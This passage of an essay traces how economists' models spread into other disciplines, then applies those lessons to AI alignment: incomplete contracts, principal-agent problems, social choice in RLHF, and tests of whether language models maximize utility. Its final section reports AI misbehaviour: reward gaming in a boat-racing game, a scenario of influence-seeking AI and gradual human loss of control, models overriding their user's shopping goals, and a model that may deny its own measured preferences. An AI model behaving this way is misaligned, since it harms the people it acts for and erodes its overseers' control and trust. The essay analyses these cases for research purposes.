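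But Freeman also noted that economists earned more than physicists and mathematicians, whose work is at least as rigorous. Demand from outside the university explains the higher pay better than rigor does. Banks and government departments hire economists, so universities have to match their offers. Business schools added to the demand. In 2004, the top 20 American business schools employed 549 people with economics doctorates, almost as many as the 637 in the top 20 economics departments.

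Employers' demand is a poor measure of whether economists are right, because employers may also pay for conclusions they like. Luigi Zingales looked at 150 widely downloaded papers on executive pay and found that those without a business school author were less likely to defend pay levels and more likely to criticize them. Economists who admire business may choose to work in business schools, so the pattern doesn't show that money changed anyone's conclusions.

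Governments have a different reason to consult economists, who are willing to recommend policies. An economist can compare a carbon tax with emission standards for cars and say which costs less. Fourcade and colleagues write that sociologists more often criticize a policy than propose a replacement, partly because they have less chance of influencing it. Economists' agreement on methods makes their advice more useful to officials, as it did to the judges who took Manne's courses. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) reports that policy documents about the economy, health and the environment are more likely to cite research than those about politics or law. Because the study sorted documents by topic rather than by the discipline of the research they cited, it can't show how much of this research was by economists.

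Economists' standing does not seem to depend on successful prediction. Few of them foresaw the 2008 crisis, yet Fourcade and colleagues argue that it increased demand for their advice, as the Great Depression and the recessions of the early 1980s had done. Officials in a crisis still have to decide what to do about banks and interest rates, and they have few other experts to ask.

Better evidence is a more plausible explanation for economists' influence on other scholars, but only in recent decades. Political scientists' and sociologists' citations to economics rose steeply in the 1970s and early 1980s. As late as 1990, only about a third of the citations in top economics journals went to empirical papers, so the early rise was probably due more to theory, such as the models of Becker, Downs and Olson. The growing share of citations to empirical work since 2000 fits the view that other social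 scientists now value economists' data and research designs.

Even that advantage depends partly on money. In his blog post *Wither, Economics*, Kevin Munger grants that individual economics papers are more rigorous than those in other disciplines, but he attributes the field's expansion to its disproportionate access to human and non-human capital. An economist with research assistants and access to a country's tax records can study marriage or crime in ways that a sociologist without them can't. The resulting paper may deserve its citations even if the economist's theory is no better than the sociologist's.

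## When is it justified to carry one discipline's tools into another?

Newton explained the fall of an apple and the orbit of the Moon by the same force, and this use of physics in astronomy is no longer disputed. Economists who apply their models to marriage or crime can appeal to the same ideal, that one theory explaining many facts is better than many separate theories. In *Economics Imperialism: Concept and Constraints*, the philosopher Uskali Mäki (2009) accepts this as a good reason for entering another discipline's territory, and asks what else has to hold before the move counts as progress.

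The Victorian philosopher William Whewell called it "consilience" when a theory built to explain one class of facts also explained another that its inventor hadn't considered. He thought this made the theory more likely to be true, and he knew of no such theory that had later proved false. Mäki calls that an exaggeration in light of later science. But the basic reasoning is sound. Suppose a theory starts with a 10 percent chance of being true, and a false theory has a 20 percent chance of fitting the facts in any new field. If the theory fits one new field, its chance of being true rises to 36 percent, and if it fits three, to 93 percent.

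Success in several fields is good evidence for a theory only if a false theory would probably have failed. If researchers can adjust their theory to fit nine out of ten possible results, success in three fields raises the chance that it is true from 10 percent to only 13. Williamson said that non-economists probably find it frustrating that "economics is so incredibly elastic". Becker said in an interview that he seldom met decisive evidence against rationality, because the idea is flexible and the data are often limited.

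### What adoption measures

Lazear judged economic imperialism by how much it changed what other scholars did. Mäki and Marchionni would instead ask how well a theory captures whatever unity there is among the facts, regardless of how many people accept it. Scholars may adopt a method because it is fashionable or because it comes from a discipline with more money and prestige. A method can also have influence without clear benefit, as when Manne's courses changed how judges wrote without clearly improving their decisions.

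Lazear drew a possible answer from the theory of comparative advantage. Davis (2016), in *Economics imperialism versus multidisciplinarity*, explains that on this view disciplines trade ideas as countries trade goods. Economists supply rigour, sociologists supply broader thinking, and both gain. If the trade is free, scholars who import a model presumably expect to benefit, but the benefit may be a publication or a job, which they could get from an attractive model that is wrong. Davis adds that countries also invest in each other. English owners may take the profits of a French export industry, and a discipline that seems independent may likewise have come under outside influence.

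### Scope, style and standing

In a later article, *Scientific Imperialism*, Mäki distinguishes three kinds of imperialism. In imperialism of scope, researchers in one discipline try to explain things that those in another regard as their subject, as Becker did with the family. In imperialism of style, one discipline's research methods and standards spread to another, with or without the theories behind them. For example, Riker's department at Rochester adopted mathematics to study questions that political scientists already had. In imperialism of standing, one discipline gains prestige, money or political influence at another's expense.

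Extending economics' scope to a topic like marriage is fairly harmless by itself, because no discipline owns the topic and sociologists can go on studying it. Changes in style and standing affect what those sociologists have to learn and whether they get hired. Mäki doesn't think such changes are always bad. Political scientists imported economists' methods partly because they were dissatisfied with their own, and an intrusion may end a discipline's local monopoly that protects weak ideas.

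### Mäki's constraints

Mäki thinks imperialism is justified only by ontological unification, in which the facts actually share causes, as an apple's fall and the Moon's orbit do. He distinguishes this from derivational unification, in which many results can be derived from one set of formulas. For example, a weight on a spring and the current in a simple electrical circuit can follow the same equation, though different forces are at work. If researchers don't yet know which kind of unification they have, he advises them to suspend judgment.

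His example of a purely derivational view comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who valued utility maximization because it "pulls together most of economic theory", whether or not it describes individuals accurately. Coase thought causes mattered more. He argued in 1978 that economists had done well largely because the important influences on economic behaviour can be measured in money. He thought they would lose this advantage in other fields, and he expected their success there to be temporary. In law, at least, it has lasted for decades, but this shows only that economists passed Lazear's test.

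Mäki's next constraint is that the facts a theory explains should matter. If an imported theory explained tooth brushing and dish washing while its rival explained famines and revolutions, counting the kinds of facts each covered would be a poor way to choose between them. This problem wouldn't arise if imported theories also explained everything their predecessors had, but those from economics seldom do. Becker's model of crime, for example, left out how people come to offend. Mäki leaves open whether researchers, funders or the public should judge importance.

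He also wants the theory's users to stay open to being wrong, because any test of a theory also tests other assumptions. Becker, for example, could have responded to the evidence on deterrence by giving up expected utility instead of concluding that offenders like risk.

Fine (2007), in *The Historical Logic of Economics Imperialism*, proposes that economists introduce new theories with clear reservations, which their successors then drop. Alfred Marshall, for example, thought optimizing individuals explained only part of economic life, but about a century later Robert Lucas analysed the whole economy in terms of representative individuals. Fine offers the pattern as a hypothesis for historians to check, but it fits what happened to Coase's warning about costless bargaining and to the condition Becker attached to severe penalties.

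In *Scientific Imperialism*, Mäki added an institutional constraint. Newcomers should succeed by open argument among people who tolerate rival approaches, not because their discipline has more power. If they fail, they should return to their own discipline. Riker's programme at Rochester, which kept Fenno's traditional courses alongside game theory, came fairly close to this ideal.

Davis (2010), in *Mäki on Economics Imperialism*, objects that perhaps nobody will ever meet these conditions, because economists disagree among themselves. On the family, for example, Becker's account competes with Manser and Brown's bargaining model. He thinks it would be too strong to conclude that imperialism is never justified, and he prefers to study how researchers adapt to obstacles in particular cases. But a disagreement between two theories doesn't show that both are wrong, and in this case evidence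 from British child benefit favoured bargaining. Mäki has also written that the conditions are a matter of degree, so a theory can come close enough without meeting them perfectly.

### Is extension itself a fault?

The philosopher John Dupré is more hostile. *Against Scientific Imperialism* (Dupré 1994) draws mainly on economics, and more briefly on evolutionary theory, to argue for a plurality of theories about things at the same level, such as different aspects of human behaviour. Dupré later defined scientific imperialism as the tendency to push a good idea far beyond the domain where it began, and often far beyond where it can explain much. In a passage that Mäki and Marchionni quote, he warned that as methods move away from their central uses, "their abstractions become even grosser".

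Mäki replies that it is hard to say how far a theory has moved from its original field. The same laws of motion apply to apple trees and distant galaxies, though they are many kilometres apart. If "far" just means that the theory doesn't work there, distant applications fail by definition. Theories also fail in their original fields, and one that does may still work in another. Mäki grants that failure may become more likely with distance, but says that a rule against risky extensions would also rule out most new research. This is a good argument against a ban, but a greater risk of failure is still a reason to demand more evidence for theories brought in from other fields.

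In *Scientific imperialism and the proper relations between the sciences*, Clarke and Walsh (2009) share Dupré's worry but think he hasn't justified it. They suggest two possible grounds for it. Colonization may stop a discipline from making progress it would otherwise have made, or it may stop people from expressing important values. For example, if social scientists come to describe everything in terms of markets and costs, they may undermine other ways of relating to one another that people value.

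Mäki answers that the lost progress might be trivial, and that the invading discipline or science as a whole might gain more than the colonized one loses. He adds that newcomers sometimes bring better values, as they would if they displaced Nazi science. Researchers should therefore resist bad explanations wherever they find them, and investigate whether imperialism produced them. This is difficult because nobody can observe the research a discipline would otherwise have done. But we can see when people overlook existing knowledge, as they did with the case studies of shared resources that Ostrom's colleagues later collected.

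### Was it economics that spread?

Amadae (2018), in *Economics Imperialism Reconsidered*, argues that economics was one of the fields that imported rational choice theory, not the field that exported it. Older economics described people with limited budgets trading off goods such as bread and wine. Game theory describes people who rank all possible outcomes, including war and peace, and choose strategies against others doing the same. John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist on the edge of his profession, set out game theory in 1944. Military strategists at the RAND Corporation in California took it up. Political scientists, nuclear strategists and biologists had developed their own literatures on it before most economists embraced it in the late 1970s and 1980s.

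The origin of rational choice theory matters because people may trust the theory because of what economists had already achieved with prices. If it is a newer invention from elsewhere, that record gives little reason to trust it. Amadae's history fits Riker and Schelling well, but Becker much less well. His work on discrimination and the family relied on wages, prices and limited time, all concepts from the older economics.

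Amadae also argues that rational choice theory has achieved only derivational unification. She cites Michael Desch's finding that formal and quantitative models grew to about half of the research in leading international relations journals between 1980 and 2012, while that research became much less useful to policymakers. But a model can identify real causes without being useful to policymakers. Like Green and Shapiro, she complains that the theory is hard to refute, yet people's choices among Kahneman and Tversky's gambles directly contradicted the predictions of expected utility theory.

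She also misreads Aumann's remark that certain hypotheses "pull together almost nothing" as an admission about utility maximization. Mäki's longer quotation shows that Aumann was talking about its rivals, such as Simon's theory of good-enough choices.

### Economists enter economic geography

Economic geographers study why industries, cities and wealth are where they are. In the 1990s Paul Krugman and other economists took up these questions with their own models, and many called this work "the new economic geography". Mäki and Marchionni prefer "geographical economics", partly because "new" suggests that the old economic geography needs replacing.

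In the models, concentration depends on a trade-off between the savings from large-scale production and the cost of moving goods and people. Suppose a furniture maker sells 100,000 chairs a year in the north of a country and 50,000 in the south. A second factory would cost 400,000 dollars a year, and shipping a chair between regions costs 10 dollars. Supplying the south from the north would cost 500,000 dollars a year, so the firm builds a factory in each region. If shipping falls to 5 dollars a chair, supplying the south from the north costs only 250,000 dollars, and the firm closes the southern factory. Workers then move north for jobs, and sales shift to 120,000 chairs in the north and 30,000 in the south. Even if shipping returns to 10 dollars, supplying the south now costs 300,000 dollars, which is still less than a second factory, so the firm stays in the north.

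Geographical economists hope to explain the growth of cities, differences between regions and gaps between countries with this one kind of process. Mäki and Marchionni take this as a sign that the economists are looking for shared causes, not only shared equations. But looking for shared causes doesn't show that they have found them. A city may grow because people learn from their neighbours, while a country may be rich because its courts work well. Around 2010, geographical economists admitted that evidence was scarce and often couldn't distinguish their explanation from others.

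Geographers also complained that the models left out what they most wanted to know. If our two regions had each bought 75,000 chairs, the model would predict one factory at the lower shipping cost, but not which region would get it. Ron Martin objected that the approach couldn't explain why industries settled in particular places. Allen Scott wrote that Krugman's model might describe "life on some planet somewhere in the universe". Others objected that the models left out politics, gender and the environment. Mäki and Marchionni think economists and geographers mostly ask complementary questions, which makes these omissions less serious as long as people keep asking both kinds.

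The charge that economists had invaded another discipline is weaker for geography than for marriage or crime. German economists such as Johann Heinrich von Thünen had built theories of location long before Paul Krugman worked on the subject, and geographers claimed it while most economists neglected it. Some thought Krugman was bringing back ideas that geographers had already rejected.

Geographers had better reason to worry about style and standing. Krugman wrote that "to be taken seriously an idea has to be something you can model". He allowed that people might reach important insights without formal models, but said he couldn't think of any examples. Economists wrote all of the World Bank's 2009 annual development report, *Reshaping Economic Geography*, and geographers complained that it largely ignored their work. Mäki and Marchionni find it suspicious when economists influence policy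 because of their discipline's prestige and not because their explanations are better.

Some geographers proposed leaving economic questions to the economists, warning their colleagues that they couldn't "lie down with the lion" and be anything but prey. Others replied that this would give up the very questions the economists were taking over. A third group wanted to ignore the economists. A handbook and a new journal were meant to bring geographers and economists together, but a study of citations in 2005 found that they still mostly ignored each other. Mäki and Marchionni recommend that geographers talk to the economists, because criticism could make both sides state their assumptions more clearly. They answer "yes and no" to the question of whether to resist this kind of imperialism. They welcome the attempt to explain where economic activity takes place, but not any attempt to use prestige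 to push other approaches aside.

### Do scattered papers build knowledge?

Munger thinks economists' papers on other disciplines' subjects can each be excellent but add little collectively. He was responding to a list of new working papers by economists on subjects such as mammograms and the legalization of marijuana. He thinks one study can't show how a result varies from place to place. Economists don't have time to follow up on thousands of topics, and the top journals reward a small number of extremely thorough papers. Other economists are unlikely to take up the same question, and specialists in the subject may lack the statistical training to challenge the answer.

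Suppose a policy saves 2 lives per 100,000 people on average, but its effect varies between places with a standard deviation of 4. If the effects follow a bell curve, the policy increases deaths in about 31 percent of places. A study in one place could measure the effect there perfectly and still give the wrong idea of the average effect. The average of 20 such studies in places picked at random would have the wrong sign only about 1 percent of the time. Researchers from another discipline who choose places that suit their methods may be misled more often than if they chose at random.

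In *Yeah, we're imperialist!*, the blogger wyclif, who works in an economics department but has a doctorate in political science, replied that Munger had described good papers whose critics lacked the skill to answer them. "And this is our problem?" wyclif asked. If sociologists cite a careful study by an economist instead of a weaker one by a sociologist, wyclif argued, good work has won. The blogger accepted that researchers need many trials on each topic. But if economists switched from studying school shootings to studying unemployment benefits, people would know more about benefits and less about shootings, unless criminologists with the same skills took over.

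This answers any complaint about where a paper comes from, but it leaves open who will do the other 19 studies. Munger's criticism applies better to researchers who work in another field briefly than to economic imperialism in general. Economists and criminologists have tested deterrence for half a century, and DellaVigna and Linos could pool trials of nudges because government teams had kept running them.

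A commenter on wyclif's post recalled the economist Rachel Croson's advice to work with good people in the other field, go to their conferences and publish in their journals. The commenter thought most economists didn't do this, and that some therefore wrote rigorous papers that completely missed the point. But the commenter had tried publishing in other disciplines' journals and learned that those articles wouldn't count towards promotion.

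## What does this history suggest for outsiders bringing formal tools to AI alignment?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. They have borrowed contract theory, voting theory and expected utility from economics and neighbouring fields. Many of the borrowers were computer scientists looking for help with their own problems, so the process looks more like Riker bringing game theory into political science than like Becker moving into the study of the family.

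### Contracts that leave things out

A designer who trains an AI system by reinforcement learning writes a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to spin in circles collecting points without finishing the race. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and economics, compared such failures to the problem of incomplete contracts, which economists and lawyers had studied for decades. A complete contract would state what a worker earns for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, for the reasons Williamson gave and because courts can't verify everything.

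Suppose a woman pays a man for each box he carries across a room. Their contract doesn't mention vases, because the room has none. If someone later leaves a vase in his path, he walks round it, but a robot rewarded only for each box it carries across would knock it over. The man knows he might have to pay for the vase, lose his job or feel ashamed. Laws and customs fill the gap in his contract, but the robot's reward function has nothing similar to supplement it.

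Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that a faulty reward function is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for it. They also borrowed a result from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that rewarding an easily measured task can draw effort away from a job's other tasks. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary spends 10 hours on test practice, worth 10 dollars an hour to her pupils, and 10 hours on creative problem-solving, worth 15 dollars an hour, for a total of 250 dollars. A bonus for test scores might get her to work 22 hours, all of them on test practice, which would be worth only 220 dollars. Similarly, a self-driving car with a strong reward for speed may get worse at cooperating with other drivers, which is harder to measure.

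Contract theory doesn't supply the laws and customs that complete a human contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield noted that Granovetter had urged economists to take these seriously in the 1980s, and they gave AI researchers the same advice. They proposed building systems that predict what a community would condemn and count it as a loss. Language models have since learned a great deal about human norms from text, so this looks less remote than it did in 2018. But a system that can predict that people would condemn an action may still take it.

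### Agents who know more than their employers

Principal-agent models address a different problem: an employer (the principal) can't see everything the worker (the agent) does. Suppose the woman has foreseen the risk to the vase, which is worth 200 dollars, but can't watch the man work. He has a 50 percent chance of breaking it if he is careless and a 10 percent chance if he is careful, which takes 20 dollars' worth of effort. If she could watch, she would pay him 20 dollars to be careful. Since she can't, she promises a bonus if the vase survives. Care raises his chance of getting the bonus by 40 percentage points, so it has to be at least 50 dollars to make the effort worthwhile. He then expects 45 dollars for 20 dollars' worth of effort, and economists call the extra 25 an agency rent. She still gains, because the 45 dollars she expects to pay cuts her expected loss from 100 dollars to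 20.

The economist Robin Hanson used this literature in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* to criticize the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable proxies for what people want, some systems seek influence, and humans gradually lose control. Hanson took this to mean that smarter agents would extract such large rents that people would end up worse off for using them. He objected that economists had found no such pattern, even though their models typically assume perfectly rational agents. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old king, who isn't obviously worse off with abler ministers.

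In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong replied that Hanson's argument works only if institutions or rivals can stop the agent from abusing its power. For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) then searched the literature and consulted specialists in contract theory. They found little in it about either side's case. Christiano told them that his scenario needed only ordinary rents, because the worst harm comes later, when AI systems use what they have accumulated. In our example, the man's rent in the model is an extra 25 dollars. If he spends it on a gun and shoots his employer, the rent doesn't include that loss.

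Carlier and Davidson also considered accidents, in which an AI system does something disastrous that its designers hadn't known it could do. Nearly all principal-agent models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they exclude such accidents. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They still thought new models could help estimate how much wealth AI systems might gain.

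Hanson answered in the comments that people could say the same about untested assumptions in any theory in any field. That is a fair reply to general scepticism about models. But Carlier and Davidson had named a specific missing case, a principal who understands less than her agent, and that case matters most for advanced AI. Almost none of the 234,000 papers Hanson found on Google Scholar seem to cover it, so they are weak evidence about it.

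According to a comment under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a 2023 study by S. Phelps and R. Ranson found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the objectives of the person they were acting for in a simple online shopping task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that alignment researchers have been inventing terms, such as "covert subversion", for things economists had already defined. If so, alignment researchers have sometimes been the ones who ignored existing work. But economists usually take the agent's goals as given, while alignment researchers also need to know how training produces them.

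### Voting on what a chatbot should say

Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a "reward model" learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual method treats disagreement between people as noise around one correct ranking. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers are combining conflicting preferences and should learn from social choice theory, the field that grew from Arrow's theorem.

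One of their examples concerns people who exaggerate. Three people rate an answer from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6, which average 5. If the first person says 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 he wants. If the developer uses the median, the result is 6 either way, so the first person gains nothing by exaggerating.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method, given unlimited data and freedom to give each answer any score, ranks answers by the Borda count, which here means how often an answer beats a randomly chosen rival. Adding a near-duplicate can therefore change the ranking. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, so A gets the higher score. The developer then adds a copy of B with a spelling mistake, which everyone likes slightly less than B. A still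 beats each of its rivals 60 percent of the time. But B beats A 40 percent of the time and the misspelled copy 100 percent of the time, an average of 70 percent, so B now scores higher than A. This could easily happen in practice, because language models produce many slightly different versions of the same answer. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but someone then has to decide what counts as close.

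The theory also helps researchers decide what to ask people. If half of them choose A and half choose B, they may all be nearly indifferent, or they may belong to two camps with strong views. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from one comparison per person, but under some conditions they can from two.

Classical voting theory left out two things that matter for AI. First, voters in an election can rank every candidate, but a reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared. It uses the same parameters to score every answer, which ties the scores together. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that a simple reward model of this kind can score answer B above answer A even when everyone prefers A, a failure that all standard voting rules avoid. Second, people use the language model, not the reward model. Further training can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference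 in the language model's output, so a fair reward model doesn't guarantee fair behaviour.

Social choice has been the most productive of these imports so far. Researchers used it to identify specific faults in a method that companies already used, and they proved new theorems where the existing theory didn't fit. Shepsle's work on Congress developed similarly after voting models failed to explain why legislatures were stable. The twelve people who wrote the 2024 paper included philosophers and a mathematician as well as researchers who train language models. The comparison with Shepsle is an inference, as is the suggestion that this mix of expertise helped.

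### Do language models maximize utility?

Many alignment researchers have assumed that a sufficiently advanced AI system will act as if it maximizes expected utility, since others could exploit it if it didn't. A system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a dollar for each swap and end up where it started, 3 dollars poorer.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reply that a system can avoid exploitation without having a utility function. Suppose someone has no preference between a job in Rome and a job in Paris, whether the Paris job pays 60,000 dollars or 59,000. She might swap the 60,000-dollar Paris job for Rome, and then Rome for the 59,000-dollar Paris job. She can prevent this by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that maximizing utility often takes too much computation.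 They also argue that calling a system a utility maximizer predicts little by itself, because even a system that does nothing maximizes some utility function. Becker's critics made much the same complaint about his hidden costs.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that gaps in preferences could even make AI safer, because a system with no preference between two sets of instructions would have no reason to manipulate its user into giving it the easier one. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build such gaps into large systems. They would also rather align AI with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, than with anyone's preferences.

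Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models already behave as if they had a utility function. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which each model preferred. They then gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divided the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

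$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The formula predicts that the model will choose $x$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84 percent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of sampled sets of three options, and in open-ended questions these models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged "in a meaningful sense". They also calculated, from curves fitted to its choices, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny this preference if asked directly.

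A utility function that fits one set of choices may not predict others. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives and counted how often a model's preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. If a model prefers a treatment that eases a disease to some alternative, for example, it should also prefer a cure to that alternative.

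| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test counts even one lost choice out of 20 at any step as a failure, so the low percentages may exaggerate the problem. But the full-sized model did worse than Mini, which we wouldn't expect if coherence simply grew with scale.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) questioned the assumption that a model has only one ranking of its options. They asked seven open-weight models to make repeated choices about jokes, moral dilemmas and facts. Their choices were too inconsistent to be random noise around a single ranking, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. When choosing whom a runaway car should hit, one model picked a male athlete over a male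 executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several consistent rankings, just as voters with consistent rankings can produce majority preferences that go in circles. The results varied by model, and one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas.

All seven models were fairly small, so the study provides little evidence about the largest ones. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) found that more capable models had more coherent attitudes to risk. These results can all be true, because the researchers measured different things. A model may rarely have circular preferences and still fail to apply a preference consistently to a stronger version of the same outcome. Expected utility has been useful here mainly because it gave researchers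 something precise to test. It also seems to describe some models on some questions.

### Cautions from earlier cases

The lessons that follow are inferences from the history of economic imperialism, not findings by alignment researchers.

Anyone who brings in a formal model should say beforehand what would count against it. Riker and Ordeshook's duty term let their theory fit almost any level of turnout, so critics could fairly ask what it ruled out. Some recent work on language models does better. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) lists conditions that a model's choices must meet before anyone treats them as stable preferences. For example, changing the label on an option shouldn't change how often the model picks it. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single stable dollar utility can reproduce the judgments a language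 model makes from a person's description of what they like. It warns that passing the test wouldn't show that the judgments match what the person wants.

Outsiders also benefit from working with people who know the systems they study. Theorists of the commons overlooked hundreds of case studies until Ostrom and her colleagues collected them, while Riker's students learned about committees from Fenno. An economist who models AI agents needs to know how developers train them, because training may change an agent's goals as well as its incentives. Alignment researchers who borrow a theorem need similar help from economists, so Carlier and Davidson were right to consult specialists.

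A written rule may have little to do with how people behave, as Ellickson found among the ranchers of Shasta County. Developers likewise shouldn't assume that a reward function, or a list of principles given to a model, describes what the model has learned, and they have to check its behaviour.

Anyone who uses a model should state the conditions its results depend on, which many readers of Coase on bargaining and Becker on punishment failed to do. In alignment, the result about the Borda count describes an ideal case with unlimited data, and the claim that GPT-4o values some lives above others depends on how the questions were asked and which curve was used.

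A shared mathematical form isn't enough either. Mäki would ask whether a badly paid worker and a badly trained AI system go wrong for the same reasons or only fit the same equations. A worker has wants before he signs a contract, whereas an AI system gets whatever goals it has from training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognized this difference but argued that a conflict of interest still arises once the stated reward differs from what people want. Their argument justifies using the models, but it doesn't show that a remedy such as higher pay would work on an AI system.

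### Where the comparison breaks down

When Becker wrote about crime, he could draw on or neglect two centuries of criminologists' thought about punishment. Alignment is much younger, so newcomers have fewer settled findings to overlook. They may also face less resistance when they are wrong, because fewer specialists have evidence from long experience. A convenient model could then shape which questions people ask before anyone has developed an alternative.

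Alignment researchers can also test their subjects far more easily than economists can. It took decades for anyone to test Becker's predictions about prejudice and wages directly, whereas Ajayi and colleagues could ask a model about 420,000 questions and change one feature of a choice at a time. An economist can't ask the same family to decide 20 times whether to have another child, with no memory of its earlier answers. Researchers can also investigate many of the details of agency problems in today's AI systems. Hanson had argued that it was too early to work on such problems while nobody knew their details.

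But easy testing doesn't guarantee good measurement. Researchers often use one language model to judge another, and in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LMs* the judge exactly matched people's verdicts on which of two answers was riskier in only 66 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for random guessing. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a careful result about GPT-4o may not hold for its successors. The dangers that worry Christiano would come from systems more capable than any researchers have tested, so researchers have to rely partly on theory, as economists do when they predict the effects of a policy no government has tried.
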